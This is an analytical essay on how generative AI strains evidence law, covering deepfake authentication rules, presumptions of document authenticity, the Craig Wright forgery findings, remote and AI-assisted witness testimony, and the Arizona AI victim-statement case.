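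The defendant argued that only someone who had witnessed the events, or who could explain how the video was made, could authenticate it. The court disagreed, holding that the woman's detailed testimony was enough. Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the defendant's lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The court acknowledged that convincing fakes are a growing risk but held that speculation did not create a genuine question about authenticity.

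This is close to the first step of draft Rule 901(c), and the Iowa court did it without an amendment. It also reached the opposite result from *M.S.* on similar evidence. The result in *Amyda* is easier to defend because the matching details were more personal than furniture. But a skilled forger who knew the victim well could supply the same details, and the defendant might then be able to show only that such forgeries are possible.

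A party can still argue to the jury that a recording is fake after the judge admits it. The Iowa Court of Appeals, which heard the case first, had treated the deepfake claim as a question of weight, meaning how far the jury should trust the video. The defendant told the jury, without supporting evidence, that the video was fake. The judge in *Martinez* also left the defendant free to argue fabrication to the jury. Capra considers that a poor result, since an unsupported claim can still sway jurors after the judge has rejected it.

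Courts have two older tools against this form of the liar's dividend. One is Rule 403, which allows a judge to exclude evidence that would mostly confuse or prejudice the jury. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message. The defence wanted to cast doubt on message screenshots in general and had not tried to connect the demonstration to Peterson's case.

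Judges can also control what lawyers say. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), defence counsel told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the court overturned the judgment for the defendant. The note to the draft rule recommends both tools. *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (2026), a law journal article, proposes a third, jury instructions written to stop parties from gaining by falsely claiming that evidence is a deepfake.

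All of these control what happens in court, but jurors may already distrust genuine video when they arrive, as participants in the Florida State University study did. A judge cannot exclude that suspicion under Rule 403, and an instruction warning jurors against deepfake claims may also remind them that deepfakes exist.

False denials also take much less effort to make than to answer. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man who had sued after a struggle with casino security claimed that someone had inserted speech he never said into the police and casino footage. His evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video. In response, the police department's systems administrator swore that the department could not add material to its recordings, and the casino company commissioned a report from a forensic analyst. The judge watched the footage privately and found no sign of alteration. Two large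 organisations could afford that response, but a tenant with one phone video of her landlord probably could not.

Hany Farid anticipated in Axios that people would claim police had doctored body camera footage, and a claim of this kind has also reached a federal court. In *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia* (2026), a man alleged that his conviction rested on deepfake footage of his arrest. The court decided his claims on other grounds, including time limits, so it did not examine the footage.

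Canada has responded by advising judges. On 20 October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council released updated guidelines to help federal judges with AI tools and deepfakes (Mach 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). A council can revise guidelines far faster than an American committee can amend a rule, but guidelines do not change the standard of proof a party must meet.

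### When the recording is fake

The opposite problem is proving that a recording is fake. The clearest success so far is *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), in which a California judge found that the plaintiffs had submitted AI-generated video testimony. Two exhibits were presented as videos of a woman named Geri Haas, but the judge found that the accent, pauses, gestures and facial expressions differed from those in another video. The speakers in the disputed clips were monotone and used odd words, and their mouths did not match the sound. A picture supposedly from a doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

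The judge dismissed the case as a punishment and a warning to others. She could do so because the forgery was poor and she had another video to compare it with. Capra calls it one of the worst deepfakes ever, and Heaton, Cleary and Navin (2026) say in *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* that the court caught it because its makers had used obsolete technology. The judge remained suspicious of other items in the case but said that the court lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate them.

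Dismissal is also a weak deterrent for plaintiffs whose whole case depends on a fake, and these are the forgers courts most need to deter. A plaintiff with a good claim loses something valuable if a judge dismisses it, but these plaintiffs lose only a claim that was worth little without the fake and the costs of bringing it. Heavier penalties would have to come from orders to pay the other side's costs or from criminal charges.

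Under the draft rule, the defendants in *Mendones* could easily have made the first showing because the faults were visible. Most victims of a good clone will have to rely on evidence that the forger did not control, such as a phone log or another recording of the same event, or demand the original file and the device that made it. If a party offers only a copy and says he has lost the phone, that may be evidence of forgery, although honest people also lose phones.

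### Other ways to write the rule

Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, proposed that judges rather than juries decide whether evidence is authentic, because studies were beginning to show that jurors cannot detect deepfakes. She told Law360 that the committee had dismissed the idea "out of hand" (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*). She later sent the committee a revised proposal that tries to balance rigorous authentication against the burden on litigants (Delfino, 2025).

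Moving the decision to judges would keep a likely fake away from jurors, who may find a vivid recording hard to forget. It would not by itself make the decision more accurate, since judges and lawyers in the Florida State study did no better than anyone else. Capra expects judges to improve because they see many cases, but a judge who admits a good fake will seldom find out, and so will seldom learn from the mistake. The better argument for having judges decide is that they can hold a hearing, order a party to produce the device, and give reasons that an appeal court can check.

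Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, propose a different second step. Under their rule, which NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025) quotes, the opponent must first show that a jury could reasonably find that AI altered or fabricated the item. The proponent must then show that the item's probative value (how much it helps to prove a fact) outweighs its prejudicial effect on the opponent.

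This lets a judge consider how much damage a fake would do, which the draft Rule 901(c) does not. But a recording's probative value depends on whether it is genuine, so the judge still has to assess that. A judge who thinks a clip is 40 per cent likely to be real might admit it under this rule if it mattered enough to the case, while one who thinks it 60 per cent likely might exclude it as too inflammatory. Two judges with the same view of the evidence could easily rule differently.

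Requiring an expert for every contested recording would give courts better information in some cases. The dissenters in *M.S.* feared that the majority had in effect imposed this requirement. In a £10,000 dispute, the expert's fee could use up most of the amount at stake, and a party could force the other side to pay it just by claiming that a recording is a deepfake. A judge can already appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706, but in civil cases the parties normally share the bill. Experts may also depend on detection software that they cannot explain to a jury.

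A higher standard for all recordings would avoid arguments over what counts as generative AI and would not require the victim of a good fake to find evidence first. However, everyone with a genuine recording would have to prove more, even when nobody seriously doubts the recording. If one recording in twenty were fake, nineteen honest people would have to meet the higher standard for each forger. People with little supporting evidence, such as those who recorded something once on an old phone, would lose most often.

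States can change their evidence rules without waiting for a federal amendment. The Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed the state's Rule 901 as in draft on its January agenda. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the Canadian province's Civil Rules Committee has prepared rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to release the text in November 2026.

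Some scholars see no need to change the American rules for deepfakes. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School argues that existing rules allow courts to deter and detect forgeries, including AI-made ones (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026). He argues that the real gap concerns ordinary witnesses who report what a chatbot concluded. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford argued in 2020 that courts had sufficient tools for deepfakes, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still thinks so.

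*Amyda* supports them, because the Iowa court rejected an unsupported denial under existing rules. *Burnley* is harder for them to explain. When a committee member asked in May whether judges could shift the burden without an amendment, a colleague replied that the current rule requires only enough evidence for a jury to find an item authentic. A judge who follows that standard must treat a familiar voice as sufficient authentication, even if she thinks the clip is probably a clone. New York's highest court has shown that judges can tighten the test on their own, but it did not first require any evidence that the videos were fake.

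## Can courts go on presuming that documents are genuine?

In England, a party offering a document usually does not have to prove where it came from unless the other side objects. Under rule 32.19 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (1998), a party admits that a disclosed document is authentic unless he serves notice that he wants it proved at trial. The notice is due by the last date for serving witness statements or within seven days of disclosure, whichever is later. Because English procedure counts anything that records information as a document, the rule covers a dashcam clip as well as a contract.

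A notice puts the burden of proof on the party relying on the document. Hopkins and Carvalho explain that, to prove a disputed diary, that party might call its author or a handwriting expert. If the challenger has no good evidence in reply, the court will accept the diary unless the evidence for it is completely incredible.

Australia's Federal Court has a similar rule, but a party must deny authenticity in its pleadings or affidavits, or give notice within 14 days of being allowed to inspect the document. Singapore's International Commercial Court allows 28 days. Queensland's state courts also let a party ask its opponent to admit particular documents, and silence for 14 days can count as an admission, according to Stonegate Legal's *Admissions Under the Uniform Civil Procedure Rules*. That procedure is safer than a general presumption, because a forger who uses it has to draw the other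 side's attention to the forged document.

### When the deadline comes too early

Hopkins and Carvalho imagine a shareholders' dispute in which one party discloses the minutes of a 1998 board meeting, apparently typed in Word 97. The minutes record a crucial decision and name real people, some of whom have died. The company supposedly lost most of its records from that period in an office move. The other shareholders overlook the minutes until the party relies on them in his witness statement, and only then suspect that a language model wrote them.

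Parties in English cases usually exchange witness statements on the same day, which is also the last day for serving a notice unless the document arrived very late. The shareholders would therefore learn why the minutes mattered only on the day of the deadline. Under the Australian and Singaporean rules, the deadline would probably have passed long before then.

A court can excuse a late notice, but the party has to ask for relief. In *Invest Bank v El-Husseini*, a bank doubted the date on a divorce agreement and served its notice two weeks late. One Essex Court's *Commercial Court judgment on CPR 32.19 and relief from sanctions* describes how the bank was still asking for relief on the sixth day of the trial.

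In *Ndungu v SPG Ltd* (2025), the claimant alleged that the minutes of three meetings and an email were forged, but had neither served notice nor pleaded forgery. Dean (2025) explains in *The Dekagram* that the judge held the claimant to the deemed admission that two of the documents were genuine, because the other side had not had fair warning of such a serious accusation. The judge considered the other two on their merits and rejected the allegations.

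A party who alleges deliberate forgery is alleging fraud, and must normally plead it openly. A party can serve a notice under rule 32.19 without accusing anyone, so the notice suits someone who has a suspicion but no proof. However, 1EC (2025) points out that the rule refers only to documents disclosed under Part 31, and that it is unclear whether it covers those disclosed under the separate scheme for business cases.

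### Which of the three grounds survives?

Hopkins and Carvalho identify three grounds for presuming that documents are genuine: parties rarely rely on fakes, forging is expensive, and being caught has serious consequences. The second ground has weakened most. They estimate that anyone with a smartphone can now take minutes or hours to make a document that would fool an untrained eye.

It is still hard to make a forged document match records that other people hold. Barnea Jaffa Lande's *Forgery in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from an Israeli law firm, describes a hypothetical synthetic loan file with a signed contract, bank statements and the 36-character code that banks use to track a payment. The code may look perfect, but the banks will have no record of the payment.

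The strongest remaining reason to presume that documents are genuine is that most parties still do not rely on fakes. But forgers do not choose documents at random. In a case with 5,000 documents, a forger has a strong reason to fake the page that decides the case but not the routine emails, so a judge who is right to trust documents in general can still trust that page too much.

The penalty for forgery is as heavy as ever, but the presumption makes forgers less likely to be caught, because nobody has to produce the author or the original file until someone objects. In a large case, a party can also hide a forgery among tens or hundreds of thousands of genuine documents.

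### How Craig Wright was caught

The entrepreneur Craig Wright claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, and brought lawsuits based on that claim. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA) asked the High Court in London to declare that he was not. Mellor (2024), in *COPA v Wright Judgment*, made the declaration and found that Wright had forged documents "on a grand scale". The Law Gazette counted 47 proven forgeries.

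COPA's forensic expert, Patrick Madden, began with 107 documents on which Wright relied. The High Court's *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (2024) describe the evidence that several were forged. A dissertation proposal supposedly from 2007 contained a hidden timestamp from August 2019, left by the writing tool Grammarly. It also referred to fonts released in 2012 or later. COPA supported such findings with a letter, listed in *COPA's CEA Notice*, in which Lucas de Groot stated that the font Calibri Light was not available until 2012.

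After Madden's first report, Wright produced new documents, nearly all in formats that store little or no metadata (hidden information about how a file was made). Many came from a copy of a computer drive that he said was made on 31 October 2007 and left untouched since. Wright had set a computer's clock back to that date while adding them, but the drive's logs recorded editing in September 2023.

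The experts also recovered deleted drafts. One still referred to "The Data Protection Act 2018", which Wright later changed to a vaguer phrase that would suit 2007. Another began "Certainly, here's the LaTeX code", and Mellor upheld COPA's allegation that ChatGPT had written the material.

Wright claimed to have written Bitcoin's founding paper in LaTeX, a typesetting system. He kept the supposed source files on Overleaf, an online editor, without realising that it recorded his changes. His opponents showed the court an animation of his line-by-line edits.

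Catching Wright took a great deal of work. Madden wrote six reports, the first about 970 pages long with its appendices, according to the judgment's section on forensic document analysis. The trial took 22 days. COPA obtained a worldwide freezing order for $7.5 million to protect its claim for costs, according to FullyCrypto's *Craig Wright Hit With $7.5 Million Worldwide Freeze Order*. In a separate defamation case, another opponent was seeking about £1.5 million in costs, according to the High Court's *McCormack v Wright WFO Judgment* (2024).

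According to Mellor's July 2024 judgment on costs and injunctions, Wright agreed to pay costs on the indemnity basis, which resolves doubts about the bill in the winner's favour. That helps only an opponent who could afford to litigate. Even COPA could not accuse Wright of forging every document it suspected, because Mellor had limited the number of forgery allegations to keep the case manageable, though it could still argue that other documents were inauthentic or unreliable.

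### Would the same clues remain today?

Mellor called most of Wright's forgeries clumsy, and a careful forger could now avoid many of Wright's mistakes. The forger could ask a language model to look for anachronisms, such as a 2018 statute in a 2007 paper. He could also print a generated document, scan it and disclose only the scan, which would carry none of the original file's history. Wright tried something similar with a page of handwritten notes, converting the scan to a format without metadata. The experts identified the scanner, a model first made in 2015, only because they recovered an earlier version of the file.

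Barnea Jaffa Lande describe a shift from altering documents to manufacturing them. An examiner can compare an altered document with an earlier version, but a document generated from scratch may not have one.

Evidence outside the forger's control should stay useful longer. Wright's former solicitors contradicted his account of when they had received access to his accounting records. His screenshots of 2008 bank transactions dated from 2018, when he could no longer have accessed the bank's records of them. Generative AI does not change what a bank or a solicitor has on file. Someone who forges a document with an online chatbot may also leave a record with the company that runs it, as Wright did with Overleaf.

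Wright offered handwritten minutes of a meeting dated August 2007, on a printed notepad. The manufacturer's evidence was that this type of pad did not go on sale until 2012, but a web page suggested that it might have been available earlier, and Mellor assumed in Wright's favour that it was. He wrote that it "might have been unsafe" to call the document a forgery if it were judged on its own. He found that it was forged because its contents were implausible and Wright had forged so much else. A person who forged only those minutes might therefore have succeeded.

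### Seals, newspapers and copies in American courts

American courts normally require the party offering a document to produce some evidence that it is genuine. Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts certain items, which lawyers call self-authenticating. Its drafters reasoned in their notes from the 1970s that forging a public seal was a crime and fairly easy to detect, and that people were very unlikely to forge newspapers.

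For both, the rule depends on what the item appears to be. A paper with an apparent government seal and signature qualifies without proof that either is real.

Rule 1002 requires the original when a party wants to prove what a document, recording or photograph contains. Rule 1003 allows a machine-made duplicate instead, unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or admitting the copy would be unfair. Accepting duplicates made sense when a photocopy implied that somebody had an original.

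| Item | What the court accepts | Where its reliability comes from | Effect of cheap imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed public document, Rule 902(1) | An apparent seal and signature | Partly the difficulty of copying a seal, partly the agency's own records | The seal's appearance proves little, but the agency can still check |
| Certified copy of a public record, Rule 902(4) | An official's certificate | A checkable source | Small, if someone contacts the office |
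| Newspaper, Rule 902(6) | Printed matter that looks like a newspaper | The difficulty of printing one, and copies held elsewhere | A clipping is weak evidence, but an archive copy is strong |
| Business record, Rule 902(11) | A certificate from the record-keeper or another qualified person | A checkable source | Small for an honest business, large for a dishonest one |
| Copied electronic data, Rule 902(14) | A certificate that the copy matches, usually by hash | A checkable source file | The copy is reliable, but the source may be fake |
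| Duplicate, Rule 1003 | A copy made by an accurate process | Accurate machines and an original that someone can inspect | Large, if nobody can produce the original |

Being able to check a document against its source protects only people who have access to that source. In May 2026 the evidence rules committee voted 8 to 1 to seek public comment on adding the records of federally recognised Indian tribes to Rule 902(1). Furman reports the federal defenders' concerns that tribes may not all keep records in the same way and generally do not open them to outsiders. A defendant who doubted a tribal document might therefore have nowhere to check it. Documents from any private archive raise the same problem.

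Under the duplicate rule, a forger has good reason to offer a scan, because an examiner cannot test its ink or look for pressure marks. His opponent can demand the original, but Rule 1004 excuses a party who has lost it, unless he lost or destroyed it in bad faith. The forger could claim that it was lost in an office move. The original-document rule gives even less protection against forged emails, because any accurate printout of electronic information counts as an original.

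### Three possible repairs

Hopkins and Carvalho suggest that parties and their lawyers might one day have to certify whether AI had created or edited any document they disclosed, with false certificates punished as contempt of court. A forger would lie on the certificate, but the lawyer's signature would be more useful, because a solicitor who risks contempt has a reason to question a convenient document before disclosing it.

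The wording would also cover too many documents. Office workers use AI to draft emails and tidy minutes, so a company could truthfully certify that AI had edited thousands of genuine documents. It could not know how its suppliers had written theirs. A statement of who made an important document, when, and on what device would be more useful, because the other side could test it. Wright said that encryption had kept everyone else out of the drive he offered as proof, which made it harder for him to blame others for the changes.

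Shifting the burden of proof would help less than it seems to. A notice under rule 32.19 already shifts it, and a forger can respond by swearing that the document is genuine. The shift works better if the party relying on the document must also produce evidence that is hard to fabricate, such as the original file or a copy from someone else's records.

Cryptographic hashes are the most reliable of the three, but a matching hash, the same kind of short number that C2PA provenance records contain, shows only that a file has not changed since someone first computed its hash. A forger can therefore obtain a valid certificate for a forgery. Hashes become much more useful when a company or court lodges them with an outsider before any dispute begins. That would protect records made from now on, but not older ones such as minutes from 1998.

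### Why not make everyone prove everything?

Barnea Jaffa Lande argue that parties should have to show that their documents are authentic, using original files, logs and statements of who has held them. Hopkins and Carvalho object that proving every document would be wholly disproportionate and would favour the party with more money. If a case involves 5,000 documents and each takes 15 minutes to prove, the work takes 1,250 hours and costs £250,000 at £200 an hour.

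The richer party can more easily pay to prove its documents genuine, and may also have less work to do. A company with a managed archive can have one employee certify thousands of records, whereas a tenant may have only photographs of letters from people who have moved away or died. The company could also insist on proof of every letter to wear the tenant down.

The present rule also favours the richer party, which can better afford to search a large disclosure for forgeries before the deadline for challenging them. But requiring proof that every document is genuine would add expense to every case, including the great majority where nobody has forged anything.

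A narrower change would extend the deadline for a notice to a week or two after a party first relies on a document in a witness statement, and require that party to produce the original file or explain its absence. If witnesses rely on 20 of the 5,000 documents, the same arithmetic gives five hours and £1,000. The shareholders faced with the 1998 minutes could then at least object in time. If no file or independent copy survived, the judge would still have to decide whether the minutes fitted everything else known about the company.

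## Does live testimony still protect against invented witnesses?

When nobody can check the 1998 minutes against another record, the best evidence left may be testimony from someone who was at the meeting. A language model can write an account of the meeting, but a person still has to come to court, give that account and answer questions.

### What it costs to lie in court

A witness begins by swearing or affirming that he will tell the truth. Courts once relied on the fear of divine punishment, but today the oath matters mostly because it makes a deliberate lie perjury, which carries up to five years in prison under American federal law and up to seven in England. Prosecutors bring few perjury cases, so the risk is smaller than those figures suggest. The threat of prosecution works only if the court knows who the witness is.

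Requiring witnesses to testify in person helps protect against invented ones. Someone who appears in court usually has an address, a job and acquaintances, and the other side may recognise him or know that he was somewhere else. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 43(a) normally requires testimony in open court, and its drafters wrote in 1996 that the ceremony of a trial may be a "powerful force for truthtelling".

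Judges and jurors also watch how a witness behaves, though demeanour is a weak guide to honesty. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 reports in 2006 and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Cross-examination, in which the other side's lawyer questions the witness, gives more protection against invented witnesses. A bystander who claims to have seen the roundabout collision may have to say where he had parked, why he was there and whom he phoned afterwards. A liar must invent answers on the spot, and each one has to match records that other people hold. AI helps him only a little, by letting him rehearse with a chatbot.

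In American criminal trials, the Sixth Amendment also gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally cannot use an absent witness's formal statement unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine him. Furman describes *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert could not tell the jury what an absent analyst had stated about a drug test, even to explain her own opinion. The right protects only defendants, so it does nothing for a civil party, or for a prosecutor facing a witness the defendant invented.

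Together these safeguards mean that a false witness has to be a real person who accepts a personal risk. Suppose the driver of the red car wants a bystander to swear that the blue car swerved. If the bystander would count a perjury conviction as a loss of £30,000, and thinks the court has a one in five chance of catching him, he should want at least £6,000 to agree. In the roundabout example, forgery lost money when a fake cost that much. Cheaper fake video doesn't lower the bystander's price, and he could also confess or ask the driver for more money.

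The price is much lower if the bystander is a loyal friend, and the driver can always lie in the witness box himself without paying anyone. Courts have tolerated both problems for centuries.

### When the witness does not have to come

Much of a lawsuit happens before anyone testifies in court. In American federal courts, a person can sign a written declaration under penalty of perjury without a notary. A judge deciding whether a civil case needs a trial must normally take the evidence of the party opposing judgment as true. A declaration from a bystander who does not exist could therefore get a bad case to trial, and the prospect of a trial may be enough to make the other side settle. The other side can demand to question the bystander in a deposition, which would probably expose the forgery, but few people will pay for one in a £10,000 dispute.

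A video link is safer than a declaration because the witness still has to answer questions. But the judge sees the witness only on a screen, and software can now fake a face and voice during a call, though less easily than in a recording. A forger would do better to invent a bystander than to impersonate a colleague, because nobody in the case knows what the bystander should look or sound like. An impostor playing a colleague would also need the colleague's memories.

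No court appears to have reported a case in which a live deepfake testified as a witness, though one that fooled the court would go unreported. The false testimony in *Mendones* came in recorded clips. Newsday reported in 2025 that a man without a lawyer had used an AI-generated avatar to argue his case to New York judges by video. The avatar was presenting argument, not evidence, and the judges realised within seconds that the speaker was not real.

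Rule 43(a) allows remote testimony for good cause in compelling circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The 1996 note already told judges to identify the witness accurately and make sure nobody in the room with him was influencing his answers. Asking for a passport on camera is now a poor way to identify a witness, because the software that changes a face may also produce a picture of a passport. It is better for a solicitor or court clerk near the witness to check the document by hand.

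### Witnesses who believe the fake

Suppose a mother receives a call in her son's cloned voice and later swears that he confessed to her. She honestly believes this, so perjury law does not deter her and her manner is convincing.

Even without cloning, people's memory for voices is poor. The psychologist Frances McGehee found in 1937 that listeners picked out a stranger's voice 83 per cent of the time after a day or two, but only 13 per cent after five months. A mother remembers her son's voice far better than that, but knowing a voice well may not be enough to detect a clone. In the experiments by Barrington and colleagues, the typical listener usually took a clone for the same speaker, even straight after hearing the genuine voice. Rule 901(b)(5) allows anyone familiar with a voice to identify it, and doesn't require the witness to explain how they would have recognised a clone.

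Cross-examination still helps if the lawyer asks about the call instead of the mother's honesty. Her answers may reveal that it came from an unknown number, lasted twenty seconds and contained nothing that only her son would know. But the lawyer must first suspect that the caller was imitating her son, and jurors may resent the suggestion that a truthful woman was mistaken about her own child.

### Statements written with AI

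In English civil trials, a written statement usually replaces the witness's spoken account, and cross-examination starts from it. Solicitors have long been accused of polishing these statements until they no longer sound like the witness. A chatbot lets anyone do the same in seconds, and it may add a plausible detail that the witness accepts and later believes he remembers.

In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, published an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, and consulted on it until 14 April. According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, the council proposed that litigators declare they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. They would not have to declare AI use in documents such as legal arguments if a named lawyer took professional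 responsibility for them. The law firm Hill Dickinson, in *CJC consultation on AI in litigation* (2026), took the proposed declaration to mean that AI should not generate, edit or rephrase any part of a trial statement.

The council has since become more cautious, and will keep exploring "proportionate transparency" about AI in trial statements but not extend the idea to other documents, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI*. The Court of Appeal has recommended a similar investigation for criminal cases. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reports that the council heard fears that AI tools might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence". The law firm Weightmans, in *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*, expected the final report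 later in 2026.

A declaration would usefully make lawyers ask their witnesses how a statement was written. It would not reveal that a witness had asked a chatbot to organise his memories before he first saw a solicitor, unless he admitted it. A complete ban would hurt people who use AI to translate or to cope with dyslexia. The witness's first account in his own words is more informative evidence, so a rule requiring solicitors to keep a recording or notes of the first interview would give the cross-examiner something to compare with the finished statement.

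The council's proposal also applied its heaviest duty to the statements that a court is most likely to test. Judges usually decide applications made before trial, such as a request for an urgent injunction, on written evidence alone, so an embellished statement is less likely to be caught there.

### A dead man addresses the court

In *State v. Horcasitas*, an AI-generated speaker affected the result even though everyone knew AI had made it. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. The first jury's verdicts were thrown out because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone, and a second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter.

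At the sentencing hearing in 2025, ten people spoke in support of Pelkey, and then the court watched a video (OPB, *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*, 2025). In it, a likeness of Pelkey, introduced as a version of him "recreated through AI", thanked the speakers and forgave Horcasitas. His sister, Stacey Wales, had written the words, and she told Gault that she had meant to sway the judge (*Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, 2026).

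Judge Todd Lang said that he "loved that AI" and felt the forgiveness was genuine. He also said he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence, which Pelkey's family had requested, according to CBS News. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Lang then imposed 10.5 years, which was the standard term for the offence and also the longest available, because the state had alleged no aggravating factors.

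The video had some support at the time. Gary Marchant, a law professor on an Arizona Supreme Court committee that studies AI in courts, thought its value outweighed its prejudicial effect in this case, according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*.

Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, so he had to show fundamental error on appeal, a much harder test than the ordinary one. The state replied that the video reflected what Wales sincerely believed her brother would have said and was consistent with something he had written, which his brother read aloud in court. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos shown at sentencing.

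On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction, vacated the sentence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) gives the fullest account of the opinion. The judges started from *State v. Rose*, a 2013 Arizona Supreme Court decision about photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his graveside. The photographs came close to being unfairly prejudicial, but they recorded a real event. The AI video did not reflect actual events, and the judges said its contents came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister".

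The judges objected mainly that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes a dead man would have said and what he did say. The likeness had also described the video as a true representation of who Pelkey was. The video opened with a notice that AI had made it, but the judges wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error." They found the video's real footage of Pelkey acceptable.

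Draft Rule 901(c) would not have kept this video out, even if it had applied at sentencing, because Wales never pretended that the video was a recording of her brother. Arizona law already lets victims' relatives speak at sentencing without cross-examination, so the AI did not remove a chance to cross-examine her. If she had read the words herself, the judge would have seen a grieving sister giving her opinion, whereas the video presented that opinion with her brother's face and voice.

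Until recently, only a film studio could have done that, so Arizona had never needed a rule against it. The judges noted that no Arizona case had addressed an AI depiction of a victim offered in this way. The difficulty of making such a depiction was what Surden calls a latent structural constraint, and a court replaced it with an explicit rule only after one family had got past it.

The ruling is less convincing on how the video hurt Horcasitas. A message of forgiveness ought to have helped him, yet he received a longer sentence than the prosecutors wanted. The judges acknowledged that the record did not show precisely how the video affected the sentence, but they had no doubt that it did. The vivid portrayal of a generous victim may have made the killing seem worse. Wales objects that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, although the remarks quoted in the opinion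 refer to it several times.

Gault reports that the same judge will decide the new sentence and that Wales is prepared to read the script aloud. Lang will hear the same words without seeing the face, though he will almost certainly remember it.

### Evidence from a machine that nobody can question

Parties can also present evidence that they acknowledge came from software. A police officer might tell a jury that a facial recognition program matched the defendant to a camera image, without knowing how the program works. Draft Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence deals with this kind of evidence.

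Rule 702 requires a party offering an expert's conclusion to show that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Draft Rule 707 would impose the same requirements on AI output offered without an expert. According to Furman, the party would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

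The rule matters because cross-examination does not work on a program. A lawyer can ask a human expert what she ignored, what would change her mind and how often she has been wrong, and she risks perjury if she lies. The officer who ran the program cannot answer those questions for it. A lawyer could type them into a chatbot, but its reply would be new output that might not describe how it reached the first answer, and there is no penalty if the reply is false. The note to the draft calls the inability to cross-examine a concern and suggests warning jurors that machine output can be wrong.

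An opponent can test a program on thousands of cases with known answers, which is impossible with a witness. This substitute for cross-examination depends on access. Under the note, judges should consider whether opponents and independent evaluators can use the system and whether anyone can reproduce its output.

Jeffrey Bellin instead proposes treating what an AI "told" a witness as hearsay, according to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog. Hearsay rules generally keep out second-hand reports of what another person said, and their exceptions would identify the output worth admitting. This approach fits the officer who repeats a chatbot's conclusion, but many of the exceptions rest on human reasons for honesty. For example, one assumes that people seldom invent statements that damage their own interests, but a program has no such interests to protect.

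The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reports that it held two hearings on proposed Rule 707 and received more than 70 written comments. In May 2026 it revised the draft but decided not to publish it again for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect.

### Should everyone come back to the courtroom?

Requiring witnesses to attend in person would stop impostors from using a false face on video, and it would make lying more uncomfortable, but honest witnesses would bear the cost too. Suppose that attending costs £300 more than joining by video, and that an impostor who gets through costs the honest side £10,000. Even if attendance stopped every impostor, it would pay for itself only if more than 3% of remote witnesses were impostors. An equally effective £30 identity check at a nearby solicitor's office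 would pay for itself above 0.3%. If an impostor would cost the honest side £1 million, attendance would pay for itself above 0.03%.

These figures are illustrative and leave out people who would not testify at all. A tenant's best witness may have moved abroad, where no court can compel him to return, or may be unable to take a day off work. If he stays away, the court loses truthful evidence, which helps a landlord whose own employees can attend.

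Requiring witnesses to attend in person would also not solve the problem of the mother who believes the cloned call, because she would come to court and repeat what she heard. In *Horcasitas*, the judge and the victim's family were in the same room, and the video still influenced the judge.

Judges could order a witness to attend when there is a particular reason to doubt who the witness is. The obvious example is a bystander who appears late in the case, supports one side on the decisive point and has never met anyone on the other side.

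## What does a signature prove, and who pays when it is forged?

Nobody can cross-examine a signature, and the people who watched someone sign may be dead by the time anyone disputes the document. For important transactions, the law therefore often requires a particular form, such as a signature, a seal or two witnesses.

Kennedy (2024) explains in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy* that the American legal theorist Lon Fuller identified three functions of legal formalities in 1941. They provide evidence that the parties agreed (the evidentiary function), make people think before they commit themselves (the cautionary function), and give them a clear way to mark a promise as legally binding (the channelling function).

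When signatures are easy to forge, they mainly lose value as evidence. A woman guaranteeing her brother's debts still stops to think before she signs, even if someone else could easily copy her name, and she still knows that signing makes the promise binding. The channelling function, which is to mark a promise as binding, weakens only for outsiders, such as a lender who has to act on a signed paper without having seen anyone sign it.

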